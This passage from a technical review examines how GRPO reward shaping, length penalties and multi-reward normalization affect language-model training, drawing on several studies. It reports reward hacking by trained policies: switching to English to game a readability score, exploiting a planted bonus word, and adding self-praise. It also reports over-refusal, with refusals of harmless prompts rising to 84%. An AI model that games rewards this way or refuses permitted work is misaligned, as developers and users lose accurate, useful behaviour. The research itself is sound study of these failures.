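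GRPO's division by the standard deviation can speed up the substitution. If length accounts for half the variance of a group's scores, and confidence and quality for a quarter each, removing length leaves confidence and quality each with half of the remaining variance. The division restores the advantages to their usual size, so both features have twice as much influence as before, measured by squared advantage. Whether this helps or hurts depends on which of the two the policy can increase more easily.

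### The evidence for substitution

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using groups of four and the same Skywork reward model as the GR3 study. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge with open-ended questions, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

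| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the strongest penalty, the policy became less accurate on open-ended questions yet slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

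It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the experiment did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the new responses. A penalty strong enough to discourage useful text could produce much the same result. There was also little length exploitation to correct, since training without the penalty had added only 12 tokens. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer removes a large bias that a policy is exploiting. The size of the damage is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

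The other experiments did not use group-relative training. The researchers applied two published length corrections to five reward models, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses from an unchanged policy. One correction estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among responses to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model's correlation went from +0.065 to −0.138, so it favored shorter answers more strongly than it had favored longer ones.

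Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, a developer should measure length bias among responses to the same prompt. The other correction removes a length-associated direction from the reward model's internal representation. It weakened the correlation between length and reward within prompts for all five models and improved the selected AlpacaEval responses for four of them. Neither test measured confidence or sycophancy, so although the failures show that a correction can miss its target, they don't show that another bias took over.

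Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed 14,375 existing responses from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement, but the link between length and endorsement is only a correlation, and sycophancy did not clearly change in the GRPO experiment.

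The counseling experiment with a retrained reward model is closer to the situation the theory describes, since correcting the known faults led the policy to develop mostly different ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite a PPO experiment in which a policy trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and its remaining fault was refusing too readily. The fault that replaces the old ones evidently varies, so it is hard to choose in advance what to measure.

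A correction for one feature therefore needs testing on the policy it produces. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend trying a correction with at least two starting policies and reporting length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness for each. The chat results for GR3 show that the policy can score well without writing longer responses, but they don't show whether it also became overconfident. The TriviaQA results are a reason to use the weakest penalty that keeps length under control. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points with a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, and by 15 percentage points with double that penalty.

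## Combining several reward models

A length penalty gives the policy a second objective alongside the reward model's score. Many developers also use a separate reward model for each quality they care about, such as helpfulness and safety. The simplest way to combine them is to take a weighted sum of the scores and apply GRPO's formula to the total. The reward whose scores vary most within the group then has the most influence, and the developer's weights may have little effect.

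### The reward with the largest spread dominates

Suppose a helpfulness model and a safety model score four responses, and the developer gives both a weight of 1. The two sets of scores are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Safety | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 7.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
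| Advantage, adding first | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Standardized helpfulness | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Standardized safety | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Advantage, standardizing first | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If the developer adds the scores before standardizing them, GRPO strongly reinforces B, which is helpful but less safe, and discourages C, which is safer but unhelpful. The advantage has a correlation of 0.995 with helpfulness and 0.10 with safety. Standardizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71 and gives B and C equal advantages. Tripling the safety weight instead would raise the correlation with safety only to 0.29. A weight of 10 would balance the two rewards here, but not on a prompt where their spreads have a different ratio.

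Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general formula for reward i:

corr(r_i, A) = (σ_i² + sum of covariances with the other rewards) / (σ_i · σ_total)

For uncorrelated rewards this is σ_i/σ_total, or 0.2/2.01 for safety in the example. The covariances matter when rewards conflict. If helpfulness and safety had a correlation of −0.5, the advantage's correlation with safety would be −0.42, and training would tend to make responses less safe even though safety has a positive weight. Standardizing the rewards first would give both a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage.

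A difference in spread between two reward models can reflect how much people agree about each quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.0 in helpfulness means that 88% of people prefer the more helpful response, while a gap of 0.2 in safety means that only 55% prefer the safer one. But each reward model learned from its own comparisons, and neither dataset shows how much helpfulness a person would give up for safety. The developer has to choose that trade-off, and if they add the raw scores, the two models' scales determine it.

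### MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues' method, also called MO-GRPO, applies GRPO's formula to each of K rewards and adds the results:

A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − mean_k) / std_k

Standardizing K uncorrelated rewards before summing them makes each contribute equally to the sum. Each standardized reward has a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of K. Each also has a covariance of 1 with the sum, so its correlation with the sum is 1/√K, whatever its original scale.

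The researchers first tested the method on an artificial problem in which a small network chose among 50 options. Three rewards measured each option's value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The problem suits MO-GRPO well because differences between the options account for only about 1% of the variance in the noisiest reward.

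They then trained three 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned model that rates a translation's accuracy, and the other was jReadability, a readability measure for Japanese. GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the untrained model.

| Policy | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against untrained model |
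|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The jReadability scores varied more than the BLEURT scores, and GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. MO-GRPO prevented this. However, Qwen's win rate was 88.8% although both rewards barely changed, so the judge must have been responding to something that neither reward measured.

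In a similar experiment with Chinese, most of MO-GRPO's advantage over GRPO came from blocking a single exploit, which was answering in another language. Llama produced 69% of its outputs in a language other than Chinese after GRPO training, compared with 6% after MO-GRPO training, and the win rates were 33.2% for GRPO and 71.7% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that was not in Chinese, GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%, so improving the reward closed most of the gap without any change to the algorithm.

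The third experiment, on general instructions, combined a learned preference model, RM-Mistral-7B, with a rule that rewarded answers close to a reference answer's length. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both nearly unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, even though training brought almost no improvement. The two rewards may have largely cancelled each other out. If two standardized rewards have a correlation of −0.8, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 1.41 if they are uncorrelated, and MO-GRPO does not scale the sum back up.

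### GDPO

Researchers at NVIDIA reached nearly the same method starting from a different problem. *GDPO* shows that adding rewards before standardizing them can hide which response met more of the requirements. With two 0/1 rewards and groups of two responses, GRPO's advantages are always −1 and +1 unless the totals tie. If one response earns nothing, the other therefore gets the same advantage for one point as for both. Standardizing each reward separately and then adding gives advantages of ±1 for one point and ±2 for both.

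The paper also claims that this decoupled normalization can distinguish responses whose total rewards tie, but its example fails when the two rewards have equal weights. In the example, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so each has a total of 1. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardized rewards cancel and every advantage is still zero.

Reward model scores are fine-grained, so neither kind of tie is common. For learned rewards, the stronger argument for decoupled normalization is that the rewards have unequal spreads, as Ichihara and colleagues identified.

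GDPO adds the standardized rewards, with optional weights, then divides the sums by their standard deviation across the batch. Without this division, four uncorrelated rewards would produce advantages twice as large as one reward would, making the KL penalty relatively weaker. Some training runs without it failed to converge. The divisor is the same for every prompt, so prompts on which the rewards agree count for more. With two rewards, a correlation of 0.8 within the group makes the advantages three times as large as a correlation of −0.8.

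*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with only one reward, GDPO's advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by a factor that is constant within each batch. GDPO therefore keeps the strengths and weaknesses of per-group scaling, which it applies to each reward separately.

All of GDPO's experiments used rewards that a program can check. On the tool-calling task described earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The competition mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on the AIME problems after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Before this training it scored 29.8%, but with much longer answers.

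The mathematics experiments also show that changing reward weights can have little effect even after decoupled normalization. The length reward was much easier to improve than correctness, so the policy maximized it first. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit on AIME. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better.

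| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for a correct short answer | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With learned rewards, a developer could likewise count helpfulness only when the safety score passes a threshold, though Bradley–Terry scores provide no natural one.

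GDPO did not consistently outperform GRPO when other researchers reran the comparison. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling, again with checkable rewards. With two rewards, the average accuracy score on held-out prompts was 0.479 for GRPO and 0.474 for GDPO. With three, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO 0.397, though GRPO's runs varied widely. With four, they were again almost equal. GDPO earned clearly more training reward than GRPO with three and four rewards, so higher training reward is weak evidence of a more accurate policy.

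### Comparisons with learned helpfulness and safety models

Two studies compare GRPO and GDPO when both rewards are learned. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on general instructions, using one reward model for usefulness and another for harmlessness. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a similar pair of models, three times per method. The table shows each score averaged over three sets of test prompts.

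| Policy | Usefulness, GRPO | Usefulness, GDPO | Harmlessness, GRPO | Harmlessness, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 | 5.22 | 6.34 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.87 | 5.06 | 5.98 | 6.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.11 | 5.17 | 6.41 | 6.44 |

GDPO improved both harmlessness and usefulness for Qwen2.5-7B. It made little difference to Qwen3-4B, where the gain in harmlessness was smaller than the variation between runs, and it made Llama a little less harmless but more useful. If the two reward models' scores already had similar spreads, standardizing them separately would change little. Liu and colleagues graded the policies with the same reward models used to train them, so their figures cannot show whether a policy improved or only exploited those models better.

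Each study also proposes a further method. GD²PO discards responses whose standardized advantages have opposite signs, such as B and C in the example, so training concentrates on responses that both rewards favor or both disfavor. This raised the combined average for Qwen2.5-7B from 5.60 to 5.70. ORPG computes a separate gradient for each reward. It partly evens out the gradients' sizes when they broadly agree. When they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. ORPG scored 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, a far larger gain than GDPO's. For these two rewards, it subtracts the group's mean and puts the advantages on a shared scale, so large gains do not seem to require equalizing the rewards on every prompt.

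### Rewards that overlap

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence when there are three or more rewards. Suppose a developer adds a second safety model that gives almost the same scores as the first. If each reward is standardized separately, the advantage correlates 0.89 with safety and 0.45 with helpfulness, because safety is counted twice.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening, which removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. Whitening can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With two rewards weighted a and b, this happens to the smaller weight when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the reward for correct answers and the reward for correct answers in the right format had a correlation of about 0.98. The policy learned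 to leave out the formatting, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

The researchers recommend merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, including reward models trained on similar data. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a milder correction, but when applied to GDPO, this correction multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it cannot restore the balance between rewards.

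### Noise in a reward that barely varies

Separate standardization amplifies scoring error on prompts where the responses don't meaningfully differ in one of the qualities. Suppose the user asks how to poach an egg, and all four responses are perfectly safe. Their helpfulness scores are 7, 7, 3 and 3 as before, and their safety scores are 0.701, 0.699, 0.701 and 0.699, differing only because of scoring error. The standardized safety scores are again +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2, the same as when safety differed meaningfully. Response B is as helpful as A but gets no reinforcement because of an error of 0.002 points. Adding the raw scores before standardizing would have made this error negligible.

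This is the same noise amplification that per-group scaling causes, but it now affects each reward separately. In Olaleye and colleagues' formula, GDPO multiplies the developer's weight for reward k by 1/σ_k(x) on prompt x. In the example, a point of safety reward counts 200 times as much on the egg prompt as on the earlier one. If most training prompts are harmless, a safety model could add noise to most groups.

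None of these studies measures the effect with a learned reward. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that it occurred in their experiments, where the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that earned it. GDPO would have scaled up those small differences as if they were large. They offer this as one of three possible reasons why GDPO earned less training reward than their method, but they did not run the comparisons that would distinguish between the three.

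*DVAO* (2026) does the opposite, giving more weight to rewards with higher variance within the group to suppress "low-variance noise". That would help on the egg prompt, but it also favors whichever reward has the larger numbers unless the rewards share a common scale. Its tests covered mathematics and tool use, not preference models.

A compromise is to center each reward separately within its group and scale it across the whole batch. With a divisor of 0.2 for safety and 2.0 for helpfulness, the error on the egg prompt would contribute 0.005 to an advantage of about 1, while the two rewards would still have equal influence on the earlier prompt. Ichihara and colleagues tested a version of this in translation, using a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward from an older dataset. This version prevented reward hacking and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that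 a sensible scale matters more than standardizing within each group, but warn that the statistics differ between datasets, which can make training unstable. Computing the divisors from the current batch should reduce that problem.

### Constrained GRPO

Some requirements are easier to state as a limit than as a weight, for example that no more than 1% of responses may break a rule. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt GRPO to such limits. Each response has a cost C of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes

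S = λ_R · R − λ_C · C

where R is the main reward. After each batch, the trainer compares the share of responses that broke the rule with the limit. If the share is too high, the multiplier λ_C rises, and if it is below the limit, λ_C falls. The multipliers are positive and sum to 1, so a higher λ_C also lowers λ_R.

Standardizing S as a whole interferes with this mechanism. Girgis and colleagues show that the effective multiplier on the standardized cost is λ_C · σ_C/σ_S, which depends on the spreads in each group. The next table uses multipliers of 0.9 for the reward and 0.1 for the cost. In both groups, half the responses break the rule and the cost is uncorrelated with the reward.

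| | Reward has a standard deviation of 2.0 | Every response has the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effective multipliers, standardizing S: reward, cost | 1.00, 0.03 | –, 1.00 |
| Effective multipliers, standardizing R and C separately: reward, cost | 0.90, 0.10 | –, 0.10 |

In the left-hand group, the cost has less influence than its multiplier indicates. In the right-hand group, S varies only with the cost, so the multiplier has no effect, like the coefficient of the prediction bonus in the ALFWorld experiment. Standardizing the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers fixes this.

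An experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal in a simulated grid while avoiding lava fits this explanation. In one test, the researchers fixed the weight on lava instead of adjusting it. When they standardized the combined reward, a weight of only 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely. When they standardized each reward separately, the agent became gradually more cautious as the weight increased, and it reached the goal more often.

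Girgis and colleagues then tested both versions on driving simulations and on GSM8K. For driving, they trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and capped the rates of collisions, leaving the drivable area and going in the wrong direction at 1% each. For GSM8K, the policy had to make its answers as short as possible while keeping the rates of correct, properly formatted and whole-number answers above set minimums.

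| Measure | Combined standardization | Separate standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, overall score on real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, overall score on synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Staying in the drivable area, real scenes | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% |

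Separate standardization was better on every measure, though the driving policy still left the drivable area far more often than the 1% limit allowed. The largest GSM8K model wrote answers about twice as long (257 tokens versus 120), as expected when accuracy takes priority over brevity. If no policy can meet a limit, the limit's multiplier keeps rising and can stop progress on everything else, so the researchers set lower accuracy targets for the smaller models.

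Programs computed all of these rewards and costs. To use the method with a learned safety model, a developer would need a threshold that separates acceptable responses from violations, which a classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples could supply. A cost based on that threshold would avoid the problem with the egg prompt, because four safe responses would all have a cost of zero and safety would not affect the update. The classifier's systematic errors could still distort the cost.

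## Results with helpfulness and safety rewards

Most of the experiments on combining objectives used rewards computed by programs. Fewer studies have trained policies on learned helpfulness and safety scores. The best-known example is the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training.

### DeepSeek-R1's last training stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the two reward models that DeepSeek built for this stage. For helpfulness, DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of responses to questions outside mathematics, programming and logic. It ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average difference. To limit length bias, it kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset. For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and trained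 a second model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to minimize interference with the reasoning before it. The safety model also scores the reasoning, because harmful material can appear there.

Each prompt has one main reward. Mathematics, programming and logic prompts get a rule-based reward for correctness and format. Every other prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its responses get a score from that set's reward model plus the format reward. All responses also earn a bonus for keeping their reasoning in the intended language. Helpfulness and safety scores are never combined within a group, so the one with the larger spread can't dominate the other. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps across the batch, because without it a reward model whose scores differ by several points would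 outweigh a verifier's 0s and 1s. The drawback is that the helpfulness model doesn't score responses to safety prompts, so a bare refusal may score as well as a tactful explanation.

The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. Their supplement shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness model only on non-reasoning questions, so the model had not been trained to judge the ability that declined.

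The table compares this last stage with an earlier reinforcement learning stage that used no preference rewards.

| Benchmark | Earlier stage: before | Earlier stage: after | Last stage: before | Last stage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
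| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

Scores on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points in the last stage but barely improved in the earlier one. The preference rewards are therefore the likely cause, although DeepSeek reports no run without them. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format for judges. Human voters on the website Chatbot Arena did put the finished model in shared first place in January 2025, after a correction for style, but there are no votes on the model from before the last stage to compare with.

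### Reasoning before a chat response

DeepSeek-R1 mixed several rewards, so its results cannot show how much a policy gains from reasoning when a preference model is the only reward. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They used about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach four small models to write a plan before responding. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 7,500 real user prompts, with eight responses per group and a KL coefficient of 0.001. A Skywork reward model scored only the final response. Each of the four models had a counterpart that learned from the same examples with the plans removed.

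Each cell in the next table gives the score before and after GRPO. The chat score averages three benchmarks, one of which is scored from −100 to 100.

| Policy | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, reasoning | Creative writing, no reasoning | Creative writing, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 11.5 → 35.4 | 75.2 → 84.2 | 75.1 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 18.8 → 34.7 | 61.9 → 60.9 | 69.5 → 65.7 |
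| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 19.4 → 44.0 | 78.5 → 83.6 | 78.7 → 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 39.2 | 65.4 → 72.6 | 71.0 → 75.6 |

Most of the chat improvement came from GRPO, which added 15 to 25 points even without reasoning. After GRPO, the reasoning policies scored 3 to 8 points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts. This gap grew during reinforcement learning for the two Instruct models but shrank for the other two, whose advantage therefore came from the Gemini examples.

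The creative-writing results are less consistent. GRPO improved the writing of three policies but made Qwen2.5-7B's worse, both with and without reasoning. After training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote better without reasoning than with it.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a blind human comparison of the Llama-3.1-8B policies on 50 prompts. The reasoning policy beat its non-reasoning counterpart on 31 of them (62%), which could be due to chance.

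Results are less favorable on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow exact instructions, such as a ban on commas. During GRPO, the reasoning Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 56.0 to 36.4, and the Instruct version's fell from 72.3 to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the declines to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response follows such instructions. DeepSeek-R1's IFEval score rose in its last stage, which Guo and colleagues link to instruction-following data in the training mix.

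Mixing in verifiable prompts can also protect or improve other abilities. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the reasoning Llama-3.1-8B for 120 steps on chat prompts alone, on mathematics alone, or on alternating batches of the two. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 18.8 to 19.4 with chat training alone, to 24.7 with mathematics alone, and to 24.0 with the mixture. The mixture kept 88% of the gain from chat training alone on WildBench, one of the chat benchmarks, but only 41% on AlpacaEval, probably in part because it included half as many steps on chat prompts.

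### Comparing algorithms and reward models

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reinforcement learning loop and trains the policy on pairs of responses to favor the better one. Here, the policy generated the pairs before training, and the reward model ranked the two responses in each.

| Policy | Chat: DPO | Chat: PPO | Chat: GRPO | Writing: DPO | Writing: PPO | Writing: GRPO |
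|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 75.6 |

GRPO was best at chat for every policy, leading PPO by 1.3 to 10.2 points. PPO was slightly better at creative writing for three policies and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, but without reasoning, GRPO did better than PPO at writing in three of the four cases. The study therefore supports choosing GRPO for chat but gives no clear winner for writing. The paper's formula for GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, and the paper does not state whether the software also divided by the standard deviation, so the study doesn't settle whether that scaling helps.

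The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. With a newer Skywork model, the reasoning Llama-3.1-8B reached a chat score of 39.0 instead of 35.4. With ArmoRM, it reached only 14.8, and its creative-writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3. Slow learning from closely spaced rewards cannot explain that fall, because a policy that had hardly changed would have kept its earlier score. The choice of algorithm made comparatively little difference in the REINFORCE++ chat experiment.

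Scoring the reasoning along with the response also lowered the average over seven benchmarks, from 42.1 to 36.4. Preference models are trained on finished answers, so a rough plan is unlike their training data. The result supports DeepSeek's decision to score only the final answer for helpfulness, as NVIDIA also did for Nemotron 3 Nano.

### Reasoning and reward hacking

A policy that plans its response may also find errors in the reward sooner. Bhaskar and colleagues added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward, to any response that contained the word "absolutely".

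| Training step | Responses with the word, no reasoning | Responses with the word, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning policy exploited the bonus about 30 steps earlier, even though it started with fewer chances to discover the bonus. Both policies ended up using the word almost every time, so reasoning changed only the timing of the exploitation.

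Without the planted bonus, both kinds of policy added about 170 words per response, but their other habits differed somewhat. The policy without reasoning added 6.8 bullet points per response, while the reasoning policy added 3.1. Self-praise rose by 22 percentage points in the reasoning policy and by 11 in the policy without reasoning. The reasoning policy also ended more often with an offer meant to keep the conversation going. Self-praise and closing offers are harder to catch with a simple formatting penalty than bullet points are.

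### Safety scores from the training reward model

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained policies on 6,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. Their reward model, a small network called RoBERTa-base, scores each response from 0 to 1 on politeness, safety, meaningfulness (how much substance it has) and actionability (how much practical use it has). The network learned these scores by regression on labeled responses rather than comparisons between them. The reward weights the four scores equally, and GRPO standardizes the total within groups of four responses. The training used no KL penalty.

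The policies were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table gives each score before and after training, measured with the same reward model on 1,000 other prompts.

| Policy size | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| 14 billion | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

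Every score rose, and safety rose most. But the scores came from the same reward model used in training, so a small human check is more informative. Three annotators compared replies from the original and trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

Li and colleagues also replaced the four scores with a reward model that predicts only the combined score. The smallest policy's safety score was then 0.72 instead of 0.70, but its meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and it refused a bit more often than necessary. They conclude that separate scores keep the objectives in balance. But GRPO receives a single total in both versions, so any real difference must come from how accurately the two networks predict that total. A gap of a few hundredths could also be ordinary variation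 between runs.

All the prompts were adversarial, so the study could not measure whether the policies had begun to refuse ordinary requests. An independent test would count harmful replies using a classifier that was not used in training, and would also count refusals on harmless prompts.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Rates of harmful answers and of refusals to harmless questions need to be read together, because a policy can reach a low rate of harmful answers by refusing everything. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from supervised training in *ThinkSafe*. They taught Qwen3-0.6B to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them. The model's rate of harmful answers, averaged over three benchmarks, fell from 63% to 31%, but its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 5% to 84%.

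DeepSeek's own evaluation reports both kinds of error, unsafe answers and refusals. On 1,120 sensitive questions, GPT-4o judged 25.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. R1 declined to answer 5.6% of the questions and V3 declined 8.1%. Guo and colleagues give no results for the model just before the last training stage, so it is unclear whether the safety reward failed or prevented worse results.

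R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 58% of its responses were safe when the judge saw only the final answer, but only 35% were safe when the judge also saw the reasoning. The safety model had scored the reasoning during training, but this did not solve the problem. Many failures involved copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. DeepSeek's online service adds a filter that screens conversations for keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review the suspicious ones. With this filter, unsafe answers fell to 8.5% and rejections rose to 27.3%.

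### Why uniform groups teach little about refusal

GRPO learns whether to refuse only from groups that contain both refusals and answers. The reason follows from splitting the probability of a response. If y is an answer that complies with the request x, then

log π(y | x) = log P(comply | x) + log π(y | x, comply)

The first term is the policy's overall tendency to comply, and the second is its choice among compliant answers. If all eight responses in a group comply, the first term is the same for all of them, and so is its gradient. GRPO multiplies that gradient by the sum of the eight advantages, which is zero. The update can change how the policy complies, but it has no direct effect on how often. The same holds for a group of eight refusals. (Averaging over tokens gives responses of different lengths different weights, so in practice a small remainder survives, but it depends on length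 as well as on the scores.)

With a 0/1 safety reward, a group whose responses all receive the same reward has zero advantages and provides no training signal. A learned safety model can still score those responses differently, as this example with four responses to a harmful request shows.

| Group | Safety scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four comply | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
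| Three comply, one refuses | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.95 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, +1.73 |

When all four responses comply, GRPO strongly reinforces the least harmful one, which may just be vaguer or include a warning. The policy learns to refuse only from groups that contain a refusal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones:

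1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the probability of a safe response. At a p of 1%, it would take 69 responses per prompt to make a mixed group more likely than not. In their experiments, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. If the policy had responded unsafely half the time on every prompt, chance would have produced only one such group in 256. Safety therefore depended mostly on the prompt, and sampling the same prompt again seldom produced a different outcome.

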